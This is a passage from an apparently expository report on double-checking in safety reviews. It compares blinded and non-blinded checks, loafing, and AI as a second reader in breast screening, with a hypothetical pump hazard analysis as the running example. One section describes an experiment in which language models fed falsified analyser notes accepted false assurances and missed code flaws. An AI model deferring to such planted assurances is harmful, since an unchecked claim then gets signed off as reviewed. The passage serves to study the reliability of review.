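None of these formulas can predict that an extra person will lower the catch rate, because none accounts for people trying less hard as the team grows. Swain and Guttmann considered that possibility and thought it would rarely, if ever, lead to more errors overall. For that to happen, the worker would have to become so careless that the extra mistakes outnumbered the ones the checker caught.

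Suppose two engineers each miss 30% of errors when working alone. If their misses were independent, each would have to miss more than 55% before the pair did worse than one engineer alone. Under high dependence, that threshold falls to 42%. If loafing lowered each engineer's catch rate by a quarter, as in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, the rate would fall from 70% to 52.5%. The pair would then catch 77% of errors if independent, but only 65% under high dependence. That is less than the 70% one engineer would catch alone, so loafing and high dependence together would make adding the second engineer harmful, though neither would do so on its own.

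Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that severe loafing can be enough on its own. In Cheng's model, each of n people checks independently, and all suffer the same penalty B if an error gets through. Each person chooses a miss rate m, and a lower miss rate takes more effort, c(m). One person's care matters only if everyone else has missed the error. Each new colleague makes that less likely, so everyone checks a little less carefully.

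Suppose an error is present with probability p and each of n people misses it with probability m. Each person adds effort until the cost of slightly more care equals its expected benefit: −c′(m) = p × m^(n−1) × B. Multiplying both sides by m and dividing by B shows that the chance of an error getting past the whole team, p × m^n, equals −m × c′(m) / B. Adding people raises m, so the team becomes more reliable only if the cost of slightly more care falls by a larger percentage than m rises (an elasticity greater than 1).

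Suppose one person working alone misses 30% of errors. With an elasticity of 2, each member of a pair would miss about 45%, and the pair would catch 80%. With an elasticity of 1, each would miss about 55%, and the pair would catch 70%, the same as one person. With an elasticity below 1, the pair would do worse than one person. Nobody seems to know the elasticity for hazard analysis, so a company can't use the condition to tell which case it is in. The result also depends on the penalty being shared, so it may not apply to people who expect individual feedback.

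The nuclear formula gives almost exactly the same 80% for high dependence without any loafing. A company whose pairs caught 80% of errors could not tell from that figure alone whether the reviewers needed more motivation or different knowledge.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied similar reasoning to nuclear security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when officials wanted more guards at US nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he argued that more guards could make a site less secure in three ways. An additional guard might be an insider who helps the attackers, an example of a common-mode error, a single failure that defeats several protections at once. Guards might leave the work to one another. Managers might take greater risks because they felt better protected, which Sagan called overcompensation.

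Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that these arguments are a reason to think carefully about the number of guards, but do not prove that adding more would bring no substantial benefit. A simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supports part of Sagan's case. In it, adding guards could make a security system worse because of common-mode error. Shirking wasted effort and added to this problem, but overcompensation did not make the system backfire.

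The balance may be different for a hazard analysis. An insider guard can open a gate, but an extra engineer who reads a draft carelessly usually leaves it no worse, unless that engineer talks a colleague out of a correct finding. Overcompensation looks like the greater danger, because a company may skip a bench test of the pump when its hazard analysis has two signatures. At a miss rate of 30% and high dependence, the second engineer catches 35% of the errors that the first one misses. If the skipped test would have caught more of those errors, adding the reviewer has made the pump less safe.

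## Choosing what each reviewer sees, and in what order

A company that has two engineers review and sign off on an AI draft still has to decide who reads what first. The engineers could look for hazards themselves before opening the draft. They could both start from the draft and check it separately. Or one could check the draft and add comments, and the other could continue from there.

| Step | People judge first | Both start from the draft | Second engineer starts from the first's comments |
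|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each engineer lists hazards from the design documents and test logs | Each engineer receives the AI draft | The first engineer receives the AI draft and comments on it |
| 2 | Each submits the list and only then opens the AI draft | Each checks it without seeing the other's comments | The second engineer receives the draft with those comments |
| 3 | They compare both lists with the draft | They merge their comments | The second engineer confirms, removes or adds comments |

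In the right-hand column, the second engineer can see the first engineer's result while checking it (a non-blinded check). The other two procedures use blinded checks, in which neither engineer sees the other's result until both have finished.

Engineers who start from the draft can't see each other's work, but they have both read the draft, which may make them less likely to consider key bounce. Seeing a colleague's result or a machine's result can affect a reviewer, and researchers have mostly studied these two effects separately.

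### Hiding one reviewer's result from the other

People tend to check less when they can see that a colleague has already done a good job. Cymek describes a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs in which people looked for errors in a document that someone else had already reviewed. When the earlier reviewer was highly reliable, the second reviewer spent less time and missed more errors. This did not happen when the earlier reviewer was less reliable.

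Cymek and Manzey (2022) tested whether hiding the first result prevents this. Their participants did three jobs at once in a simulated chemical plant, including quality control. In one experiment, nobody saw their partner's ratings, and neither first nor second checkers reduced their effort. In the other, second checkers received the ratings of a highly reliable partner. They checked much less and found fewer defects than people working alone, and they didn't put the saved effort into their other work. Even so, the teams in both experiments checked more products and found more defects than individuals did.

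Cymek's 2024 experiments repeated the comparison with people who had only one task. The participants searched 320 blurred images that imitated mammograms, sharpening one small area at a time, and clicked whenever they found a letter E, of which there were only 36. A coloured frame reminded them to move on if they spent more than about nine seconds on an image.

The blinded experiment had 60 participants and the non-blinded one had 57. In the non-blinded experiment, second inspectors saw red squares that they believed their partner had placed. Cymek had scripted the squares to mark every target in the first 240 images and none of the nine in the last 80.

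| Measure | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: targets found, average out of nine | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| Blinded: false alarms in 320 images | 1.60 | No significant difference | No significant difference | 3.00 |
| Non-blinded: targets found, out of the last nine | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
| Non-blinded: false alarms in 320 images | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |
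| Non-blinded: seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |

Cymek found no sign of loafing in the blinded experiment. Neither first nor second inspectors searched a smaller area, spent less time or found fewer targets than people working alone. Pairs found 71% of the targets, and people working alone found 40%. Given the rates at which first and second inspectors found targets, two fully independent people would have found about 73%, so the pairs lost very little to shared misses. Reviewers of a hazard analysis would probably share more misses, because only some engineers know about key bounce.

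The blinded pairs raised nearly twice as many false alarms as individuals, which is about what two people produce if each makes the usual number of mistakes. This increase comes from adding an inspector, and the non-blinded pairs had it too. Over the session, a blinded pair raised 1.4 extra false alarms but found about 11 more targets.

The non-blinded results are harder to interpret. Second inspectors spent 21% less time per image than first inspectors, which could be loafing, but only 8% less than people working alone, a difference that could easily be chance. About two thirds of the 21% gap arose because first inspectors took longer than people working alone, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. First inspectors knew that a colleague would see their marks, which may have had the same effect as the promise of individual feedback in the Berlin group's earlier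 experiments. With about 20 people in each group, Cymek could detect only large differences, so some loafing by second inspectors remains possible.

Second inspectors became much less willing to raise a doubt. They averaged 0.42 false alarms, significantly fewer than first inspectors or people working alone. This saves time when their doubts would have been wrong. But on the pump review, the company wants the second engineer to write down even a vague suspicion that one key press might register twice.

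Cymek judged neither procedure clearly better, because pairs found similar shares of the last nine targets (70% blinded and 67% non-blinded). The comparison is weak because the partners' computers were not connected and Cymek combined their results afterwards. In the non-blinded experiment, second inspectors therefore never saw the real marks of the first inspectors they were paired with. The scripted marks they saw instead included no wrong ones, so the experiment could not show whether second inspectors would correct a colleague's mistake or accept it. Cymek also cites a Dutch breast-screening study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015), in which radiologists who read mammograms blinded found marginally more cancers and raised slightly more false alarms.

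A colleague's reputation may matter less than the quality of the work the second reviewer sees. In an experiment by Bertović (2016, also described by Cymek), some second inspectors of a copper component were told that their predecessor was highly experienced. They found as many flaws as other second inspectors, probably because they could see that this predecessor had caught only 66% of the flaws. An engineer who finds row after row of an AI draft correct would have more reason to relax.

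### Checking after a machine

The circuit-board experiment in *Lean back or lean in?* resembles the situation of an engineer checking an AI draft alone. In it, 42 students each searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some received boards that a robot arm seemed to have inspected and marked. The others worked alone while the robot seemed to inspect different boards nearby. The robot didn't actually inspect any boards, and the researchers had placed the marks themselves. They correctly marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session but left out five of the 24 defects in the last quarter.

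Students who checked after the robot found an average of 3.30 of those five defects, while students working alone found 4.23. Those who had the robot's marks therefore missed more than twice as many (1.70 against 0.77). Yet both groups searched about 90% of each board, took about the same time and said they had worked hard.

The researchers suggest that students who trusted the robot looked at the defects without taking them in. If so, even a record of how long engineers spent on each row would not show that they had checked it properly. But the evidence for the effect is weak. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to count only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

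The robot still reduced the number of missed defects, assuming students left its correct marks in place. Students working alone missed about 20% of the 96 defects, or 19, while students and the robot together missed about 1.7. If the students had inspected the boards unaided and then merged their marks with the robot's, the combined result would have missed about 0.8. Showing them the marks first therefore added roughly one missed defect, and removing the robot would have added about another 17. These figures depend on the robot finding 95% of defects, a rate the researchers chose. A less capable machine would leave more for the person to find, though people might also trust it less.

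### How blinded checks fare in hospitals

Many hospitals have long required two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent check, each nurse verifies details such as the drug and dose without hearing the other's answer. In a primed check, one nurse first tells the other what to expect.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, found insufficient evidence that two nurses prevent more errors than one. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organisation, disputed that conclusion in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, which acknowledges the shortage of good studies but recommends using the checks judiciously. Both positions are compatible with the evidence, partly because many studies did not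 record whether the second check was independent.

In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses who gave 5,140 doses, and recorded whether each double check was independent or primed. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses and set out the steps in detail. The nurses made an independent check for 36 of them (1%) and a primed check for 92.5%. For the rest, they skipped the second check or left it incomplete.

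The primed checks had no detectable benefit. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without a complete one. The rates are high because they include any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After the researchers adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time. Independent checks were too rare to show whether they work.

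For another 1,577 doses, a double check was optional. Nurses double-checked about a quarter of these, and made 29 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 37 without. The doses they chose to double-check may have differed in other ways, so the check may not explain the whole difference. A second check may also work better when somebody wants one.

Nurses have practical reasons for sharing the answer. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a second nurse make double-checking harder. Nurses are also less likely to double-check as required if they think the risk is low. One nurse in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, said of a familiar dose that "it was right on Wednesday,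 it’s still right today". On those wards, primed checks had become a way to get the two signatures the hospital required. An engineer reviewing the fifth version of a pump analysis might reason the same way about a row that two colleagues have already signed.

When nurses do check independently, they catch more errors, but far fewer than the simple multiplication rule predicts. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in 2026, tested 82 nurses from two children's hospitals in simulated medicine rounds. The rounds included seeded errors, which are known errors planted to measure how often reviewers catch them. Nurses caught 66.3% of these when checking alone and 77.7% with an independent double check.

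Two fully independent checkers who each caught 66.3% would together catch 89%, so the nurses achieved about half of that gain. Swain and Guttmann's formula for high dependence gives 77.5%, almost exactly the observed result. Blinding therefore does not make two people statistically independent.

| Experience | Caught with a single check | Caught with an independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| Less than five years | 73.0% | 67.0% |
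| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |

The whole benefit came from the experienced nurses. The apparent loss among early-career nurses could be chance, but they showed clear signs of loafing. They caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Cymek's blinded inspectors showed no such decline, but they didn't know their partners. A junior nurse may expect an experienced colleague to catch whatever is wrong. If engineers behave similarly, hiding their comments from each other will not be enough to stop a junior engineer from leaving the hard rows to a senior one.

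Outside medicine, *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) also found that pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. The experiment had 198 people work in pairs to spot misrouted trains. People were also more accurate when they only had to match items than when they had to analyse information, and most of a hazard analysis requires analysing information.

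### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A single reviewer can also commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. This is meant to prevent anchoring, which is relying too heavily on an initial suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea in 2021, along with other ways to make people think before accepting AI advice. Newer work suggests that people who answer first still give the AI's answer a lot of weight.

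In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made one assessment on their own and then another with AI advice. In the second, they gave the AI's answer almost as much weight as their own first judgment. The AI's influence was stronger under time pressure. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which limited time also increased anchoring. Even engineers who have already listed hazards themselves may therefore defer to the AI's draft if they don't have enough time to compare it with their list.

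People are also more likely to stick to a first answer when they feel sure of it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an analysis of 206 cases, from 27 people, in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale reduced the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, even after accounting for whether the person and the AI were right. Answering first may therefore protect a confident engineer from bad advice but also make that engineer ignore good advice. The sample was small, and the researchers decided on this analysis only after collecting the data.

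Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed more than 41,000 yes-or-no decisions from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. People who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong.

The stubbornness that Berger and colleagues measured may matter less when engineers list hazards than when they give a yes-or-no answer, because an engineer who finds a new hazard in the AI draft can add it without giving up anything on the original list. It may matter more for the row on air in the line, where the engineer and the draft can flatly disagree about whether the alarm is enough.

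Berger and colleagues compared AI advice with a procedure that keeps the judgments separate. A person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. Suppose each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability a, and all their errors are independent. The chance of a correct final answer is then

pa + p(1 − a)p + (1 − p)ap.

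The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the other two, only one of them is right and the second person sides with the correct answer. For a single person who receives AI advice, the corresponding formula is

pa + p(1 − a)(1 − f) + (1 − p)ah,

where h is the share of correct advice that people adopt when they had the wrong answer, and f is the share of wrong advice they adopt when they had the right one.

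The AI was right in 77% of the cases in the data. This example assumes that people alone are right 70% of the time. People who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right (h) and 20% of the time when it was wrong (f). At those rates, people who see the AI's advice are 75% accurate. If the first person and the AI instead judge separately and a second person settles disagreements, accuracy is 81%, provided the two people's errors are independent. But in the data their errors were related: when settling disagreements, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. With those rates, separate judgments are 78% accurate, so shared errors remove about half their advantage over showing people the AI's advice.

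Across the ten datasets, separate judgments were on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than AI advice. They were 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right but 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong, a drawback that matters for safety. Per 100 cases, separate judgments gave about eight more correct answers where the AI was right and about three fewer where it was wrong. The advantage disappears if a mistake made when the AI is wrong does three times as much harm as one made when it is right.

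The procedure also closes a case as soon as the person and the AI agree, so if neither the engineer nor the AI thinks of key bounce, nothing prompts a second engineer to look. Nobody in the study actually worked this way, because Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure by combining decisions that people had made separately.

None of these results comes from a study that had similar reviewers do the same task, some before seeing the AI's answer and some after. The case for asking engineers to work first therefore rests partly on the circuit-board experiment and partly on reasoning such as Siddique's model of how a draft narrows a reviewer's search.

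### Matching the procedure to the work

Blinding may add little time to a review by two people. In Cymek's experiments, a blinded pair spent 15.3 seconds on each image and a non-blinded pair 16.0, both about twice as long as one person. Passing on the marks saved no time overall because first inspectors took longer when a colleague would see their marks. The nurses' independent double check took about five minutes longer per set of medicines than a single check. Asking engineers to analyse the pump before they open the draft takes more time, since they repeat work the AI has already done and then have to compare two lists with the draft. Berger and colleagues' procedure limits the duplication by calling on a second person only after a disagreement, which happened in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

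Working before seeing the draft is worth the extra effort where an omission could kill someone and nobody has a complete list to check against. This work need not cover the whole analysis. Each engineer could spend an hour listing every way the pump might deliver a wrong dose, then submit the list before opening the draft. Someone who has seen key bounce would have a chance to remember it before reading about wrong keys in the draft. For rows about minor spills, the company can probably let the engineers start from the draft.

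Starting from the draft also makes sense when engineers can test each row against other evidence, as the law students could with the passages the AI quoted. In the pump draft, they can test the row on air in the line against the company's test log. The two engineers should still check such rows separately. The hospital and rail experiments both support independent checks, and the non-blinded procedure saved no time in Cymek's experiment.

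Passing on the first engineer's comments is most useful when false alarms cause a lot of work, such as when each doubt about a row leads to a week of bench tests. Cymek also suggests it for training. A trainee who checks after a good but imperfect inspector sees many correct examples and learns that a second check can still find something. The first inspector should miss enough problems for the trainee to find some, since an almost perfect inspector would teach the trainee that checking is pointless.

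The company could also delay the comments instead of withholding them. The second engineer would submit a separate check, then read the first engineer's comments and could add to both. The first engineer would still know that a colleague would read the comments, and knowing this seemed to make Cymek's first inspectors more careful. The experiments described here didn't test this combination, but it takes little more time than an ordinary blinded check.

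A written rule will probably not keep the engineers to whatever order the company chooses. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that nurses followed double-checking rules more often when given feedback, reminders or barcode systems that record each check, but few studies had tested these measures. Software can enforce the order more directly for a document than for a syringe, and could keep the AI draft locked until both engineers have submitted their own lists.

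## Deciding whether AI can stand in for one of the reviewers

A second engineer roughly doubles the cost of a review, so the pump company may want another AI tool to do one of the two checks. The best evidence on this idea comes from breast-cancer screening. European programmes traditionally have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), although only five or six women in 1,000 have a cancer that the readers can find. Radiologists are scarce, and hospitals have begun to use AI to reduce their workload.

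When a reader sees something suspicious, a panel of radiologists usually decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Most recalled women do not have cancer. Some women who get a normal result are diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. These interval cancers help show what screening missed, although some are fast-growing tumours that may not have been visible earlier.

### How three screening programmes used AI

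*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to AI-supported or ordinary screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study that compared scans radiologists chose to read with AI with scans they chose to read without it. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, in which an AI and two radiologists read the same scans at a Stockholm hospital.

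| Step | MASAI | PRAIM | ScreenTrustCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 | The AI tags about 57% of scans as normal and picks out the most suspicious 1.5% | The AI reads each scan in the background |
| 2 | One radiologist reads scans with scores up to 9, and two read those with a 10. They can see the score | Two radiologists read each scan, and one or both use the AI software | Two radiologists read each scan without seeing each other's result or the AI's |
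| 3 | At the end of the reading, the radiologist turns on the AI's marks | If a radiologist passes a scan that the AI finds suspicious, an alert shows where to look again | Any flag, from a radiologist or the AI, sends the scan to a panel |
| 4 | The radiologist decides on recall or refers a difficult scan to a panel of two | If either radiologist is suspicious, a panel decides | Two radiologists decide with all the AI's results in view |

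Only ScreenTrustCAD had the AI do a blinded check that could replace a radiologist's. In MASAI, the AI decided how many radiologists would read each scan, and in PRAIM it did not replace any radiologists.

| Result, with AI and without | MASAI | PRAIM | ScreenTrustCAD (AI and one radiologist, against two radiologists) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 105,915 | 461,818 | 55,581 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 | 4.7 and 4.5 |
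| Recalls per 1,000 women | 20.9 and 19.4 | 37.4 and 38.3 | 28.0 and 29.3 |
| Readings by radiologists | 44% fewer | No planned reduction | 50% fewer |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 and 1.76 | Not reported | The design does not allow a comparison |

MASAI gives the strongest evidence because it assigned women at random. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, with only seven more false alarms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) then reported two years of follow-up. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, 82 interval cancers appeared in the AI group and 93 in the other. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. That result met the trial's main requirement that AI-supported screening be no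 more than 20% worse.

Screening caught 80.5% of the known cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, a statistically significant difference. Most of the difference comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening rather than the 11 fewer that appeared later. Some of the 76 may have been slow-growing cancers that the next screening would have found, or that would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive type of early cancer, which is somewhat reassuring.

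PRAIM is harder to interpret because some radiologists read the scans tagged normal in the AI software, then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the two groups of scans differed from the start. The figures in the table come from a statistical model that corrects for this. Before the correction, the AI group had 6.4 cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues tested the correction in several ways and it held up, but the apparent reduction in recalls depends entirely on it.

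Because all three readers in ScreenTrustCAD saw every scan, Dembrower and colleagues could work out what different combinations of readers would have found:

| First readers | Scans sent to the panel | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

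Replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI led to slightly more cancers being found and slightly fewer recalls. The AI alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists, with about half the recalls. But the panels that made the recall decisions also knew what two radiologists had thought of each scan, and they would have had less information if no radiologist had read the scans first.

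Karolinska Institutet (2023) says that the hospital has used one radiologist and the AI for routine screening since June 2023, and that the AI's maker, Lunit, helped fund the study. Healthcare in Europe's *One AI, one radiologist* reports that the hospital has since found more cancers with fewer false positives.

### When only the AI flags a scan

A blinded check helps only if people act on what it finds. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, counted what the panels did with each combination of flags:

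| Who flagged the scan | Scans | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Only one radiologist | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| The AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| Both radiologists but not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

Panels recalled women about a third as often when the flag came from the AI alone as when it came from one radiologist alone. Yet the AI's flags led to the detection of twice as many cancers. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that panels were too quick to dismiss the AI. The 86 women they recalled after an AI-only flag may have been those with the clearest signs, and the other 1,800 scans that only the AI flagged may have contained few cancers or none.

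The flags also differed in how many radiologists had already passed the scan, which was two if only the AI had flagged it and one if only a single radiologist had. Dembrower and colleagues thought that knowing about two negative readings had made panels more likely to dismiss the AI's flags. They also acknowledged, as AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports, that signs only the AI picked up may be harder for a radiologist to see.

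Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) could check more of the dismissed flags in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* because they used old scans and already knew which women had later developed cancer. They kept the first radiologist's original decision for 45,602 women from two London centres and replaced the second reader with an AI from Google. Pairs drawn from 22 specialists then settled the scans that needed a panel, both for the readings with AI and for those by the original two human readers.

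The AI and one radiologist together flagged 32% of the interval cancers, while two human readers flagged 15%. After the panels decided, those figures fell to 9% and 6%, so most of the AI's advantage on the cancers people had missed disappeared.

The panels overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI, 80 of them for cancers originally found only after the screening. But they overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 wrong recalls, about 25 for every correct one. A panel that always sided with the AI would have recalled far more healthy women.

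Some of the 93 mistakes were understandable. Experts had recorded where the cancer was for 84 of them. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 cases, so a radiologist who looked there would have found nothing, but in 24 cases it had marked only the cancer. Readers also said that earlier scans, which this AI did not use, had often changed their minds.

A smaller trial gives less reason to trust flags that only an AI raises. Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader for breast* describes a site that used AI as a third reader for nearly 10,000 mammograms. The AI alone flagged 1,135 of them, and none led to a cancer diagnosis. It also missed eight cancers that radiologists had flagged. Because doctors recalled only one of the 1,135 women, the trial could hardly have found cancer in the others, but reviewing that many flags without finding a cancer would exhaust most panels.

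Panels also take time. In the study by Warren and colleagues, AI reduced first readings by 46% but increased panel decisions by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. If a panel decision takes as long as five ordinary readings, the first centre would save 36% of reading time and the second would save 44%.

The pump company should therefore count only the AI findings that its reviewers accept at their meeting. Suppose a second AI tool lists half the hazards that an engineer missed, and the reviewers keep a quarter of those, roughly what happened to the interval cancers. The review would then recover one in eight of the missed hazards. The reviewers could easily dismiss key bounce as another implausible suggestion from a tool that makes many.

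### Better programmes with biased readers

Experiments on individual radiologists make AI assistance look more dangerous than the screening trials do. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that seemed to come from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience made commission errors, rating mammograms less accurately when the suggestion was wrong.

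*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* tested genuine AI advice on 758 scans, half of them from women with cancer. With the advice, radiologists found 78% of the cancers instead of 84%, missing 23 more. They also raised false alarms for 15% of the healthy women instead of 33%, which was 69 fewer. The high share of cancers had made unaided readers unusually suspicious, and the AI seems to have moved them back towards normal. The experiment therefore shows that an AI can make readers less willing to flag a scan, but not that they would miss more cancers in ordinary screening.

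As in Skitka's flight simulator, such effects can exist alongside better results overall. If the AI flags a share A of the errors, and a reader catches a share f of the errors it flags and u of those it leaves unflagged, the total share caught is

A × f + (1 − A) × u.

Suppose a radiologist working alone catches 70% of cancers. The AI flags 85% of them, and with its help the radiologist catches 85% of the flagged cancers but only 40% of the unflagged ones. The total rises to 78%, even though the radiologist has become much worse at finding the cancers the AI misses. If the AI flagged fewer than two thirds of the cancers and the radiologist relied on it just as much, the total would fall below 70%.

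PRAIM may show this pattern. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans that the AI had tagged normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. The control group's radiologists, who did not see the tags, found 25 among 107,164 such scans, or 0.23 per 1,000. At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36, so it may have missed some 16 cancers because radiologists read those scans less carefully. The numbers are small, and the radiologists' choice of software could also explain the gap. The AI group also found 204 cancers after a radiologist accepted an alert, far more than the 16 it may have missed, though a second radiologist might have caught some of the 204 anyway.

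MASAI's designers wanted the AI to influence readers. Hernström and colleagues describe a "beneficial bias", in which a low score should discourage false alarms and a high score should make readers look harder. This works as long as the scores are right. The AI may be weaker on invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram. Screening found 31 of these cancers in the AI group and 40 in the control group, even though it found many more cancers overall in the AI group. The difference may be due to chance, but an organisation that looked only at total cancers would miss it.

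The same could happen with the pump. The company's overall catch rate may rise while its engineers get worse at thinking of rare hazards such as key bounce.

### Using one AI to check another

In screening, the AI examined the original scan. A company could instead have a second AI examine the first one's draft, or have several AI tools review the same row and see whether they agree. Running five AI reviewers is easy, but it may not help the people who read their advice make better decisions.

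In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) ran online experiments in which 348 people predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a date would want to meet again. Participants made a prediction, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then made a final choice. Each AI was right on exactly 70% of the test cases.

People were more accurate with a small panel of AIs than with a single AI, but a larger panel did not improve accuracy further. When the AIs agreed strongly, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to follow the majority, but wide disagreement confused people.

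It makes sense to trust agreement among AIs when their errors are independent. If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, they will all be right in 34% of cases and all be wrong in only 3%, so their unanimous advice will be right about 93% of the time. But the AIs in the experiment were simple statistical models that had learned from the same 500 examples, so they were likely to share errors. AI tools that review a hazard analysis may also have learned from much the same documents. If those documents rarely mention key bounce, three tools could agree that pressing the wrong key is the only cause of a wrong dose.

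The experiment used members of the public and tasks with two possible answers, so its results may not carry over to engineers. Still, a company that uses several AI tools could show engineers the tools' disagreements first. A count such as "three out of three tools accept this row" may discourage them from checking.

An AI reviewer can also accept another tool's mistake. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in 916 pairs of short programs, each pair made up of a flawed version and a fixed one. The models also received notes from a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it. Liu and Gao falsified some notes to give either a false assurance that a missing safety check was present or a false alarm that a check in the fixed version was missing.

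False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and the models contradicted them far more often than false assurances. This seems to be because a false alarm leads a model to look for the supposedly missing check, which it then finds, while an assurance makes it less likely to look.

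The pump draft's claim about the air-in-line alarm is an assurance of this kind. An AI reviewer might accept it without examining the test log, as a tired engineer might. The company would then have two signatures, one of them from the AI, on a claim that neither reviewer had checked.

Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. The best instruction in Liu and Gao's first tests failed when they repeated the experiment with new programs. A more promising method was to check each claim against the code in a separate step, and then show the model which claims had failed. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when it was given false assurances. The gain for a second model was about half as large and could have been due to chance. All the programs were single functions in C or C++, and the models could see everything they needed to check a claim. An AI reviewing the pump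 draft would need the test log as well.

### What to test before replacing an engineer

The makers of a screening AI can also train and test it on large numbers of scans from women whose later health they know, whereas nobody has a complete list of the hazards in a new pump against which to test a hazard-analysis tool. The trials therefore don't justify replacing an engineer with a language model, but they do suggest what evidence the company should collect first.

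One requirement is that the AI does well on the company's own cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's AI did well on past scans, but when 12 British sites ran it on new ones, its threshold for flagging a scan had to change because the data differed. The company could test its AI tool on the designs of its older pumps, whose faults are now known. The test should include faults the company never published, because a language model may have learned about the public ones during training.

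The AI also has to find errors that the engineer misses. In figures from ScreenTrustCAD's later analysis, an average radiologist missed 54 of the 235 cancers that were eventually found. The other radiologist flagged 65% of those 54, but 81% of the cancers that the first caught, so the two tended to miss the same ones. The AI flagged about 92% of both groups, so its misses appear completely independent of the first radiologist's.

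That calculation leaves out any cancers that all three missed. If there were another 54 of those, the AI would have flagged only 46% of what an average radiologist missed. An organisation can't establish that its reviewers err independently by using only errors that one of them found. It needs faults that came to light in some other way, such as through bench tests or hospital reports.

Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a comparison in which an AI and radiologists each raised false alarms on 10% of scans, with an overlap of only 13%. This low overlap doesn't prove that their errors are independent, because two reviewers can raise different false alarms and still miss the same danger.

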